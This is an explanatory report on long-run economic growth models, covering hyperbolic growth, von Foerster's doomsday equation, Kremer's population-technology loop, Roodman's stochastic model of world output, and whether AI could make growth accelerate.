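# Economic growth models, technological revolutions and whether AI will make growth accelerate

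## What does it mean for growth to accelerate?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the value of the goods and services that people produce. Economists track global growth with gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. A growth model is a set of equations that connects this total to its causes, mainly the number of workers, the stock of machines and buildings, and the stock of knowledge. Economists built most of these models to explain the past, but in recent years they have also used them to work out what would happen if machines could do people's work.

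Economic growth has sped up over the long run. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world product over two million years. In his preferred fit, output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and about every 909 years once farming dominated. By the end of the twentieth century, it was doubling roughly every 15 years. The early figures are rough because they rest on guesses about population. Paul Christiano's blog post *Hyperbolic growth* covers the last two millennia in more detail. The first doubling after the year 0 took about 1,000 years, and the next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The doubling that ended in 1995 took 20 years again, so growth had stopped accelerating by then.

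In the richest countries, the recent record looks different. Output per person in the United States rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, according to Charles Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth*. That is a nearly 17-fold increase, at a very steady rate of about 2% a year.

### Growth rates, doubling times and three curves

A growth rate is the yearly increase as a percentage of the previous year's level. When growth is slow, dividing 70 by the rate gives the doubling time in years. American income per person grows 2% a year, so it doubles about every 35 years. Gross world product (GWP) doubled between 2000 and 2019, so it grew about 3.7% a year, while Hanson's farming economy grew less than 0.1% a year.

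To growth economists, growth accelerates only when the percentage growth rate rises. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which any curve that bends upward is accelerating. At a steady 2%, an income of $50,000 gains $1,000 in a year and an income of $100,000 gains $2,000. The gains get bigger but the rate stays the same, so growth is exponential without accelerating in the economists' sense.

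The growth rate can rise once and then stay at its new level. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, give the example of the Industrial Revolution, which took world growth from near zero to over 2% a year. The growth rate can also keep rising, which makes growth super-exponential. Trammell and Korinek call this a "Type I" explosion if the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date, and a "Type II" explosion if output reaches infinity at a particular date.

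The table compares three imaginary economies that all start at size 1 and grow at 2% a year at first. In the exponential economy, the growth rate stays at 2%. In the doubly exponential economy, the growth rate rises by 2% of its value each year, so it is 2.04% after one year. In the hyperbolic economy, the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, so it doubles when the economy doubles in size.

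| Year | Exponential: size (growth rate) | Doubly exponential: size (growth rate) | Hyperbolic: size (growth rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| 25 | 1.6 (2%) | 1.9 (3.3%) | 2 (4%) |
| 40 | 2.2 (2%) | 3.4 (4.5%) | 5 (10%) |
| 49 | 2.7 (2%) | 5.3 (5.3%) | 50 (100%) |
| 50 | 2.7 (2%) | 5.6 (5.4%) | infinite |
| 100 | 7.4 (2%) | 595 (14.8%) | no value |

After 25 years, the two accelerating economies differ in size by only about 5%. Nobody could tell them apart at that point using data as noisy as the historical record, even though one economy's equation breaks down 25 years later and the other's never does.

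### Where the end date comes from

A single equation covers both the exponential and the hyperbolic columns. Write y for the size of the economy:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

The left side is the speed at which the economy expands, and s is a constant. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. The exponent B is the scale effect, which measures how strongly the growth rate rises with size. If B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in the hyperbolic column. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues applied this equation to world population in 1960. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) added random shocks to the equation and fitted it to GWP.

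For any positive B, the easiest way to solve the equation is to follow y^(−B), a quantity that shrinks as the economy grows. By the chain rule, it changes at the rate

−B·y^(−B−1)·dy/dt

Putting s·y^(1+B) in place of dy/dt makes the powers of y cancel, which leaves −sB, a constant. So y^(−B) falls along a straight line from its starting value:

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sBt

A falling straight line hits zero. It does so at the date T = y₀^(−B)/(sB), and since y^(−B) can be zero only if y is infinite, output becomes infinite at T. The same line, measured backwards from its end, is y^(−B) = sB(T − t). Substituting this into the growth rate s·y^B gives

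growth rate = 1 / (B × years left)

With B equal to 1, an economy growing at 2% has 50 years left, and it grows at 10% when 10 years remain. With B equal to 0.5, an economy growing at 2% has 100 years left. A smaller scale effect delays the date, but there is still a date as long as B is positive.

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity in a finite time because its doubling times shrink fast enough. In the hyperbolic column, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, then 6.25, and this endless series adds up to exactly 50 years. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the general test in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If the speed of growth is some function f(y), each small gain dy takes dy/f(y) of time, so the total time is the integral of 1/f(y) from the starting size to infinity. If that integral is finite, growth reaches infinity in a finite time. For f(y) = y·log(y),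 which produces doubly exponential growth, the integral is infinite, because successive doubling times shrink only roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and the sum of that series grows without limit.

Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence that a quantity is approaching a date at which it becomes infinite. In Ord's example, a quantity grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued, growth would be super-exponential, but the quantity would stay finite at every date.

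The date at which such an equation reaches infinity is a singularity only in the mathematical sense. Hardly anyone expects real output to become infinite. In an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Roodman reads the infinity as a sign that the model is no longer accurate, because some factor that could safely be left out before has started to matter. That factor could be natural resources or the time inventions take to spread. Ord adds that an equation can describe a process well for a long time and fail only near the end, much as exponential growth describes the early part of an S-shaped curve. A singularity in a model does not show how large the economy would get before the equation failed.

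### Why a larger economy might grow faster

The equation describes a scale effect without explaining it. For the explanation economists use a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A common version is

Y = A·K^(1/3)·L^(2/3)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), L is labour and A is technology. The exponents match the shares of income that go to capital and labour. Trammell and Korinek note that the owners of capital in developed countries have long received about a third of income.

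Adding capital alone brings diminishing returns. Doubling K while everything else stays the same raises output by only 26%, because labor, which has a weight of two-thirds in production, has not grown. Doubling output through capital alone takes eight times as much capital. This is why economists do not regard capital accumulation as the main source of lasting growth in income per person.

Doubling capital and labour together, however, should double output. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains why with the example of a factory. If a firm builds an identical factory on identical land, with identical machines and workers, its output should double. Economists call this constant returns to scale. The second factory needs its own workers and machines, but it can use the same design as the first.

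The blueprint is a nonrival idea, which means any number of people can use it at once without using it up. A million workers need a million computers, but the code for a spreadsheet only has to be written once. The economist Paul Romer put this property at the centre of growth theory in 1990 and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Both factories can use the same blueprint, so if copying the factory doubles output, copying it and improving the blueprint must more than double output. Ordinary inputs therefore have constant returns on their own but increasing returns when ideas are increased along with them.

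In the formula, A stands for ideas. Economists can't observe ideas directly, so they divide output by the combined inputs, here K^(1/3)·L^(2/3), and call the result total factor productivity (TFP). If output quadruples while capital and labour both double, TFP has doubled. TFP is the usual measure of technology, but it is imperfect because it also rises when an economy merely puts its workers and machines to better use.

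Roodman's essay gives a worked example of how increasing returns can make growth accelerate. An economy starts with one unit of each input, including technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to add one unit to every input. Doubling the ordinary inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. In the next generation, reinvestment is four times as large, so every input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold to 36. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have doubled each generation, which is ordinary exponential growth.

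In the example, if every input has size x, output is x², and each input grows at a speed equal to output. Output then follows dy/dt = 2y^(1.5), which is the equation with a scale effect B of 0.5. If growth is continuous, output reaches infinity after one generation. If growth happens in steps of one generation, as in the example, output goes from 1 to 4, 36 and then 1,764, and never reaches infinity. So whether a model has a singularity can depend on the assumption that every gain is reinvested immediately.

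The acceleration in this example depends on output feeding back into technology. The example assumes that each unit of reinvestment adds one unit of technology, however much people already know. The feedback weakens if new ideas get harder to find, and is absent if technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input to production can replace another, which matters a great deal when machines can do some kinds of work but not others. When the relative price of an input falls by 1%, buyers raise the relative quantity they use by σ%. Bicycle frames and wheels are an extreme case, with σ equal to 0. A workshop with a thousand frames and two wheels can make only one bicycle, and cheaper frames would not help it make more.

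Most inputs are less rigid than that, but the same difficulty persists for every σ below 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds a model of this kind, in which output depends on many tasks and each stays essential. With two tasks and σ at 0.5, the model's formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). One unit of each task gives an output of one half. Unlimited progress on the first task, with the second still at one unit, only doubles output, to 1. With σ above 1 there would be no such ceiling, because the plentiful task could substitute for the scarce one.

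### Output, technology and the capability of AI

People who expect AI to cause an "acceleration" may mean faster growth of output, faster improvement of technology in general, or faster improvement of AI systems. Each is measured differently, and each can happen without the others.

Output and technology can grow at different rates because output also depends on capital and labour. If factories began making machines that replaced workers, GWP could accelerate even if TFP grew no faster than before. A single technology can also improve rapidly with little effect on economic growth. Between 1971 and 2010 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or some 35% a year by the rule of 70, while American income per person kept growing at around 2% a year. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that a desktop has 100 million times more transistors than in the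 1970s, but that what its user can produce has increased far less. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) applies his argument to AI, which could improve very fast and still have only a modest effect on total output for some time.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses separate production functions for algorithms, AI capability and economic output. Human researchers and existing AI systems produce better algorithms, algorithms and computing power for training produce more capable AI, and capable AI contributes to economic output. Algorithmic progress alone cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The training time halved about every nine months, while GWP was on course to double in about two decades.

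Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI systems might rapidly get better at the tasks involved in improving AI without getting much better at the wide range of work done in the rest of the economy. Their capabilities would then accelerate in that one area, with little effect on GWP.

Even the shape of the capability curve depends on the measure used. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, as Ord points out, so the same programs have also improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. This ambiguity doesn't arise in practice for output, because economists agree to measure it in money at constant prices.

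A measure can also become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI system improves until it makes no mistakes on some set of tasks. Its average time between failures is then infinite, though its success rate has only risen to 100%. Ord warns that a widely used measure from the evaluation group METR, which rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite score would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in the test, but GWP might still be growing at 3% a year.

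## Why would a larger population make growth speed up?

The equation dy/dt = s·y^(1+B) first became famous as a description of human numbers. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and looked for the curve that came closest to them. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Their best fit was

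population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

The exponent is almost exactly 1, so population doubles each time the number of years left until a date in late 2026 halves. This is hyperbolic growth with a scale effect B of about 1.01. The 24 population estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve.

The fitted end date was 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The paper's title gives it as Friday 13 November 2026, which is also von Foerster's 115th birthday, as Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* points out. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the paper as tongue-in-cheek. The closing pages of von Foerster's paper call for a "peoplo-stat", a social thermostat that would hold families to just over two children. The fit was serious, though, and von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon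 could have used the same equation, with the population figures of his day, to find the end date to within 30 years.

The curve predicted population well for three decades. Population was still above the curve at the halfway point in 1994, according to the mathematician Brad Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, although IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it fell below from about 1993. The gap then widened quickly, since the equation gives 18 billion people ten years before the doomsday date and 179 billion one year before. Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026) reports a US Census Bureau figure of 8.2 billion for July 2026, up from 8 billion in 2023. So when the date passed, population was growing by roughly 0.8% a year, less than half its peak rate in the 1960s.

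### Communication, inventors and crowded land

Exponential growth doesn't require people to interact. If two villages each grow at 1% a year, Roodman notes, the two together also grow at 1%. Size changes the growth rate only if people affect one another. In most species, individuals do this by competing. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply more slowly as the bottle fills, and their numbers level off.

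Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people can escape this pattern because they communicate, which lets them form coalitions. In their view, humanity as a whole comes to resemble a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition plays better. They pointed to the growth of cities and mass communication, but they did not explain how a larger coalition would make the population grow faster.

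The economist Simon Kuznets proposed a more definite link in the same year, in *Population Change and Aggregate Output* (1960). He supposed for illustration that 0.05% of people are geniuses and about 10% have an above-average gift for discovery and invention. If a larger population gets the same education and equipment per person, it has more of all these people, and everyone can use what they discover. Kuznets also expected each of them to achieve more. Progress in chemistry helps physics, and both help physiology, so each person benefits when a larger group covers more fields. Creative people also seem to do better in company, which is why so much intellectual progress has happened in big cities.

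Kuznets called the argument "venturesome" and the discussion around it speculation. The argument assumes that a small population can't make up for its size by training its talented people harder, and that new knowledge won't become harder to find. He defended the second assumption by saying that the universe is vast compared with what people know about it, but later measurements of research productivity count against it.

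The Danish economist Ester Boserup proposed a different link. Boserup (1965) argued in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* that improvements in farming come from within farming communities. Where land is plentiful, she observed, people may cultivate a plot for a year or two and then leave it fallow for at least twenty. A denser population can't leave so much land idle. It has to farm more intensively, which yields more crops per acre but, according to a summary from Rogers State University, lowers output per hour of work at first, so people adopt such methods only when crowding forces them to.

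Kuznets and Boserup both expect a larger population to bring new technology, but they disagree about what happens as people get richer. Boserup argues that need drives invention, which implies that rising incomes should weaken the effort to invent. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, objects that incomes and the pace of technological change have risen together over most of history. This is hard to reconcile with Boserup's argument as a general account of invention, but her argument may still describe how farmers choose between methods they already know.

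### Kremer's model, step by step

Ronald Lee built a model in 1988 in which population and technology each speed up the other's growth. Kremer simplified it and tested it against data. His version starts with a production function:

Y = A·p^α·T^(1−α)

Here Y is output, A is technology, p is the number of people and T is land. The amount of land never changes, so Kremer sets it equal to 1. Dividing by p then gives income per person:

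y = A / p^(1−α)

People can build more factories but can't make more land, so adding people to the same land lowers income per person. Kremer puts land's weight in production, 1−α, at no more than about a third. If it is a third, doubling the population with no change in technology cuts income per person by about 21%.

The next step is the Malthusian assumption, named after the economist Thomas Malthus. There is some level of income, ȳ, at which population holds steady. Above it more children survive and population grows, and below it population shrinks. Kremer's simple model treats this adjustment as instant, so income never leaves ȳ. Putting ȳ into the income equation and solving for p gives

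p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If land's weight is one third, the exponent is 3, so doubling technology supports eight times as many people at the same income per person.

This assumption has reasonable support for the time before the Industrial Revolution. According to the summary in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999), living standards seem to have risen very little for thousands of years while technology improved and population grew enormously. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compares countries before 1500 and finds that those with better technology and more productive land had denser populations, but not significantly higher incomes.

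Kremer takes the last ingredient from Kuznets. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population:

growth rate of A = g·p

The constant g measures how inventive each person is. Now the pieces fit together. Population is technology raised to the power 1/(1−α), so it grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology does:

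growth rate of p = g·p/(1−α)

The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to 1. Better technology feeds more people, more people have more ideas, and those ideas improve technology faster than before.

The most populous countries have not been the richest or most inventive, but Kremer argues that the equation applies to the whole group of people who can share ideas, even after long delays. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, but it had the skills and institutions to use inventions from all over the world. Kremer also considers that poor people may have less chance to invent, so a sudden rise in population could reduce the total number of inventions by lowering incomes. With land's weight at a third, this would happen only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income.

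The model also assumes that ideas don't get harder to find, since each person raises technology by the same percentage however advanced it already is. Kremer relaxes this with a more general idea production function, the equation that turns research effort into new knowledge, which Charles Jones had proposed in 1992. In this report's notation it is

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of people doing research, which in Kremer's model means the whole population, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ shows how much total research output rises with the number of people, and falls below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. The simple model has λ = 1 and β = 0. Following the same steps as before gives a scale effect of

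B = λ − β(1−α)

Population growth still accelerates if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, which makes β equal to 1. With λ at 1 and land's weight at a third, B is 2/3. Each 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people, so the supply of inventors grows faster than the difficulty of inventing. Most of the strength of the loop therefore comes from the Malthusian assumption.

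### Why Lee's version never reaches infinity

Lee's model contains much the same loop, but its growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology. In a simplified version with population alone, each doubling of population adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, rather than doubling it as in Kremer's model.

Suppose population is growing at 1% a year in both models, and the next doubling raises the rate to 2%. After ten doublings, the rate is 11% in Lee's version and 1,024% in Kremer's. Lee's version therefore follows the doubly exponential curve from the table of imaginary economies, and Kremer's the hyperbolic one. Only Kremer's doubling times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total, so only his equation can take population to infinity in a finite time.

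In both models, people produce ideas and ideas support people, so whether there is a singularity depends on the choice of formula. Kremer's formula follows more directly from Kuznets's argument, because twice as many people should have twice as many ideas. But Kremer notes that his equation would produce an infinite population only if there were no demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries get richer.

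### A million years of population data

To test the model, Kremer collected estimates of world population from one million BC, when there were perhaps 125,000 members of *Homo erectus*, to 1990. He checked whether population grew faster in periods that began with more people. In his basic regression, each additional billion people was associated with 0.524 percentage points more population growth a year, with a standard error of 0.026. The constant was close to zero, as the model requires. The table compares his data with the growth rates that 0.524 points per billion would give.

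| Year | Population (millions) | Yearly growth until the next estimate | Growth at 0.524 points per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.0021% |
| 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.089% |
| 1300 | 360 | −0.03% | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The shortfall after 1300 comes from the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europe's people.

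Kremer also estimated the scale effect, B, from the data. Using estimates up to 1960, he found a B of 1.22 with a standard error of 0.112, which means that doubling the population multiplies the growth rate by about 2.3. When he changed the end date or how he weighted long and short periods, he got values from 0.91 to 1.43. He warned against reading much into the exact figures, because quite different values fit almost equally well. Still, all his estimates are far above zero, the value for exponential growth.

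The ancient figures are very uncertain, since those before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology. Kremer points out that random errors should hide the pattern he found, that larger populations grew faster. If historians undercount the people alive at some date, the population looks too small and its later growth looks too fast, which makes small populations seem to grow quickly.

A bigger problem is that the equation gets the timing of early history wrong. At 0.524 points per billion, population would take about 47,000 years to grow from 4 million to 170 million, but in Kremer's data it took 10,000. The rise from 170 million to 545 million should have taken about 800 years, but it took 1,600. The basic regression fits well overall mainly because growth rates before 1500 were so small that even large proportional errors barely affect the fit. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told Tiroler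 Tageszeitung that von Foerster's curve matches the data extraordinarily well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century, a much shorter period than two thousand years. The evidence that growth sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did so in strict proportion to population.

Another possibility is that technology builds on itself and population follows. In Kremer's own model, technology determines how many people can live, so population would rise with technology even if the number of inventors made no difference. To produce the same population history, though, a doubling of technology would have to make technology grow eight times as fast. Kremer notes that technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War without its growth speeding up by anything like that much. He could not rule out that technology had sped up its own growth in this way until recently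 and then stopped.

### Regions that the rising sea cut off

A better test needs places that started with similar technology but different numbers of people, and then had no contact with each other. The end of the last Ice Age roughly created these conditions. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea, flooded the land bridges and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island. If each region began with about the same number of people per square kilometre, the larger ones had more potential inventors. Kremer's model implies that they would be more advanced and more densely populated by 1500.

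| Region | Land (km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 | 0 | not calculated |

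Technology in 1500 followed the same order as land area. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even some Australian tools, such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if population made no difference, the four inhabited regions would have a one in 24 chance of falling into this order, or one in 120 with Flinders Island included.

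The ranking is weaker evidence than these odds suggest, because there are only five regions and they differed in more than population. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and a wider range of climates. Either could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors had no effect. The Tasmanian case is harder to explain this way, since a lack of suitable crops would not make people forget how to make bone tools.

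The model also predicts regions' population densities less well than their ranking. Kremer set the strength of the loop to match the Old World's density, but the model then predicted less than a sixth of the estimated density for the Americas. Matching the Old World also required a loop more than six times as strong as the one in his basic regression. He suggests several reasons, including too low an estimate of the population in 10,000 BC. If the model starts with 10 million people and treats sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, the predicted density for the Americas rises to about 0.2.

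### When richer people had fewer children

By 1990 the world had begun to depart from the simple model. Population rose from 3.0 billion in 1960 to 5.3 billion in 1990, which should have raised its growth rate by three-quarters, but the rate fell slightly. The gap has since widened. At 0.524 percentage points of annual growth per billion people, a population of 8.2 billion should be growing by 4.3% a year, about five times the actual rate. Since the predicted rate rises with population, the population should double in about 12 years.

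Kremer's fuller model allows for this by dropping the assumption that population adjusts instantly. Income stays constant only if population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. When technology improved slowly, an income slightly above ȳ raised births and reduced deaths enough for population to keep pace. As technology sped up, population could keep pace only at a higher income. Eventually no level of income would have made population grow fast enough. Income per person then began to climb, and beyond a certain point richer people had fewer children.

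So the loop weakened because people got richer, not because they ran out of food or space. Births per woman were about five in the early 1950s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites, and had fallen to about 2.2 in the latest ones, reported by Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). But the idea that more people produce more inventions does not explain why richer people have fewer children. Kremer took that pattern from studies of fertility and added it to the model. Someone with only the loop and the data up to 1960 would have had no reason to expect the loop to weaken. Tiroler Tageszeitung quotes the economist Javier Birchenall as saying that von Foerster mistook a temporary demographic pattern for a universal law.

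The slowdown in births broke the link from higher output to more people. It did not test the link from more people to more ideas, which could still hold while population grows slowly or not at all. But because output per person was now rising too, population became a poor measure of the size of the economy. Following the curve past the mid-twentieth century therefore requires using GWP instead.

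## What happens if the long-run curve is extended into the future?

If GWP keeps growing hyperbolically, the world economy will soon be growing faster than any country ever has. In June 2020, David Roodman wrote a paper on how seriously to take that possibility. He posted it to a preprint server in May 2026, but its data end in 2019.

Roodman contrasts two ways of forecasting. Forecasters taking an inside view reason from the details of the case. Here, the inside view is that world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing, poor countries can't catch up with rich ones forever, and American income per person has grown about 1.7% a year since 1820. Forecasters taking an outside view look instead at what has usually happened in similar cases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people forecast better when they add an outside view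 to their inside one. Roodman bases his outside view on how GWP growth has tended to change as the economy got larger.

### One history among many

The usual way to extend the long-run record is to fit a smooth curve to it and treat each departure from the curve as a separate error. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits a hyperbolic curve to world output from the year 1 to 1973. Stopping in 1973 makes the fit look better, because growth then slowed. In Roodman's data, world output grew 4.9% a year from 1950 to 1973, but only 3.4% a year from then until 2019.

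Separate errors are also a poor description of history. Suppose a plague kills a tenth of the world's people. If the plague is only an error around a fixed curve, the economy should be back on the curve by the next observation. But growth resumes from a smaller economy, and if smaller economies grow more slowly, the world keeps falling further behind where it would have been. An early invention has the opposite effect. Roodman therefore treats recorded history as one of many paths that the same forces could have produced, such as one where someone invents the wheel a thousand years sooner.

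Kremer had avoided part of this problem by using the population at the start of each period to explain growth during that period. But he still gave each period a single independent error, whatever its length. Roodman objects that running a five-year version of such a model twice doesn't produce the ten-year version, because a shock in the first five years changes growth in the next five. He tried both methods on simulated histories with a known scale effect of 0.552. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136 with Kremer's method and 0.05 with Roodman's. Roodman's method had an advantage in this test because he generated the histories from his own model.

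### Reinvestment, depreciation and shocks

Roodman adds two terms to the equation dy/dt = s·y^(1+B). Writing Y for GWP, his model is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The left side is the change in GWP over a very short time dt. The first term on the right is reinvestment, which grows faster than the economy if B is positive. The second is depreciation, such as worn-out machines and forgotten skills, so δ is normally negative. In the last term, dW is a random shock that is as likely to be good as bad, and σ sets its strength. Shocks arrive continuously, and each one changes the level from which the economy then grows.

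The square root makes shocks larger in a larger economy. Roodman chose this form because it keeps the equation solvable. With shocks, Y^(−B) fluctuates as it falls to zero instead of following a straight line, so the model gives a range of possible end dates. It also allows for histories in which depreciation dominates and the economy shrinks toward zero.

To fit the model, Roodman estimated gross world product (GWP) by multiplying estimates of population and income per person, in 1990 dollars. His figure for 10,000 BC is $1.6 billion, based on 4 million people living on $400 a year. By 2019, GWP was $73.6 trillion. Good income figures are scarce before 1500, so between the few dates that have them he assumed that income rose and fell with population. The ancient part of the series therefore mostly reflects population estimates.

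### An end date around 2047

Roodman's preferred estimate of the scale effect B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so doubling the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. He also tested for exponential growth by fitting a version with s set to 0, which removes the reinvestment term and leaves a constant average growth rate plus shocks. That version fits the data so much worse that he can reject it with great confidence.

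When the model starts from the 2019 economy, output reaches infinity by 2047, give or take 16 years, in half of its possible futures. Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043.

In the fitted model, the probability that the economy never explodes is about 10^−69. This figure follows from the equation and is not a sensible estimate of the real-world odds. Depreciation outweighs reinvestment in the model only when GWP is below about $69 million a year, so the economy would escape the explosion only if a run of bad shocks shrank it to less than a millionth of its 2019 size.

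Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the explosion possible but not inevitable. A quite different random model has the same problem. In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019), people create new goods by combining existing ones. If no goods ever disappear, their number is certain to reach infinity in finite time.

The table shows how far Roodman's results depend on the data he uses.

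| Data | Scale effect B | Median end date |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred data, with the oldest GWP figures cut by 63% | 0.49 | 2050 |
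| Preferred data, with the oldest GWP figures multiplied by 2.7 | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred data, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Economist Brad De Long's GWP series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Roodman starts in 10,000 BC because earlier figures are largely guesswork and because language, which he dates to 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, changed how ideas spread. He drops most yearly figures after 1950 because booms and slumps that soon reverse could bias the estimate of B downwards.

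Large errors in the ancient figures move the end date by only a few years, but recent data matter much more. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median end date was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data delayed it by 16 years, to 2047.

### Where the model fails

Roodman simulated 10,000 histories from 10,000 BC onwards. Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations. That is a good fit, but he had already used the same GWP figures to set the model's parameters.

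In a harder test, Roodman fitted the model only to the data before each observation and checked where that observation fell in the distribution of predictions. With data up to 1700, GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the data used to fit the model by then included some of the industrial take-off. The four observations since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, high and low results would be mixed at random, but Roodman tested this formally and found that they are not (p = 0.007). Growth was faster than the model predicts during the Industrial Revolution, and has recently been slower and steadier.

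The size of the model's random shocks is a further weakness. For an economy as large as that of 2019, the estimates imply that a typical shock moves growth by about 10 percentage points in a single year. But in Roodman's yearly figures from 1950 to 2019, growth never fell below −0.7% or rose above 7.3%. He acknowledges that tying the size of the shocks to B may misstate how random history has been. With such large shocks, a decade or two of slow growth is only weak evidence against the model.

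The model also fits income per person poorly. When fitted to that series, it produces a typical history in which income becomes infinite before 6600 BC. Income barely changed for thousands of years because population absorbed the gains, and an equation with a single variable can't represent that. When fitted to population alone, the model gives a scale effect of 0.56, about half of Kremer's estimate, and a median end date of 2175.

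### Why steady growth is hard to produce

Acceleration could still make sense in theory even though one equation failed, so Roodman also studied a model without shocks. In this model, output depends on technology, capital, population, skills and natural resources, and it feeds back into all of them except resources, which stay fixed.

He found that steady growth almost never occurs in such a model, and a simple version without resources shows why. Capital grows through reinvested output, so its growth rate depends on the ratio of output to capital, which stays constant only if both grow equally fast. The same holds for population and skills. If all three grow at the same rate, constant returns to scale make output grow at that rate too, and any improvement in technology makes it grow faster. The ratios then rise, and growth speeds up. Growth can be steady only if technology stays constant,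 and since technology also responds to output, output would have to stay constant as well.

Even a stagnant economy is unstable in Roodman's simulations. He ran two that differed by only 0.3% in their starting stocks of technology, capital and skills. In one, the economy grew slowly for thousands of years and then exploded around 1800, while in the other it declined.

The standard growth model, which Robert Solow published in 1956, produces steady growth by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output. Capital can't outpace their combined growth for long because of diminishing returns. Solow made this assumption because it matched the stable growth of industrial countries and left the causes of technical progress to later research. But Roodman argues that the model doesn't explain why growth should be steady over the very long run, because the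 steadiness comes from the assumption.

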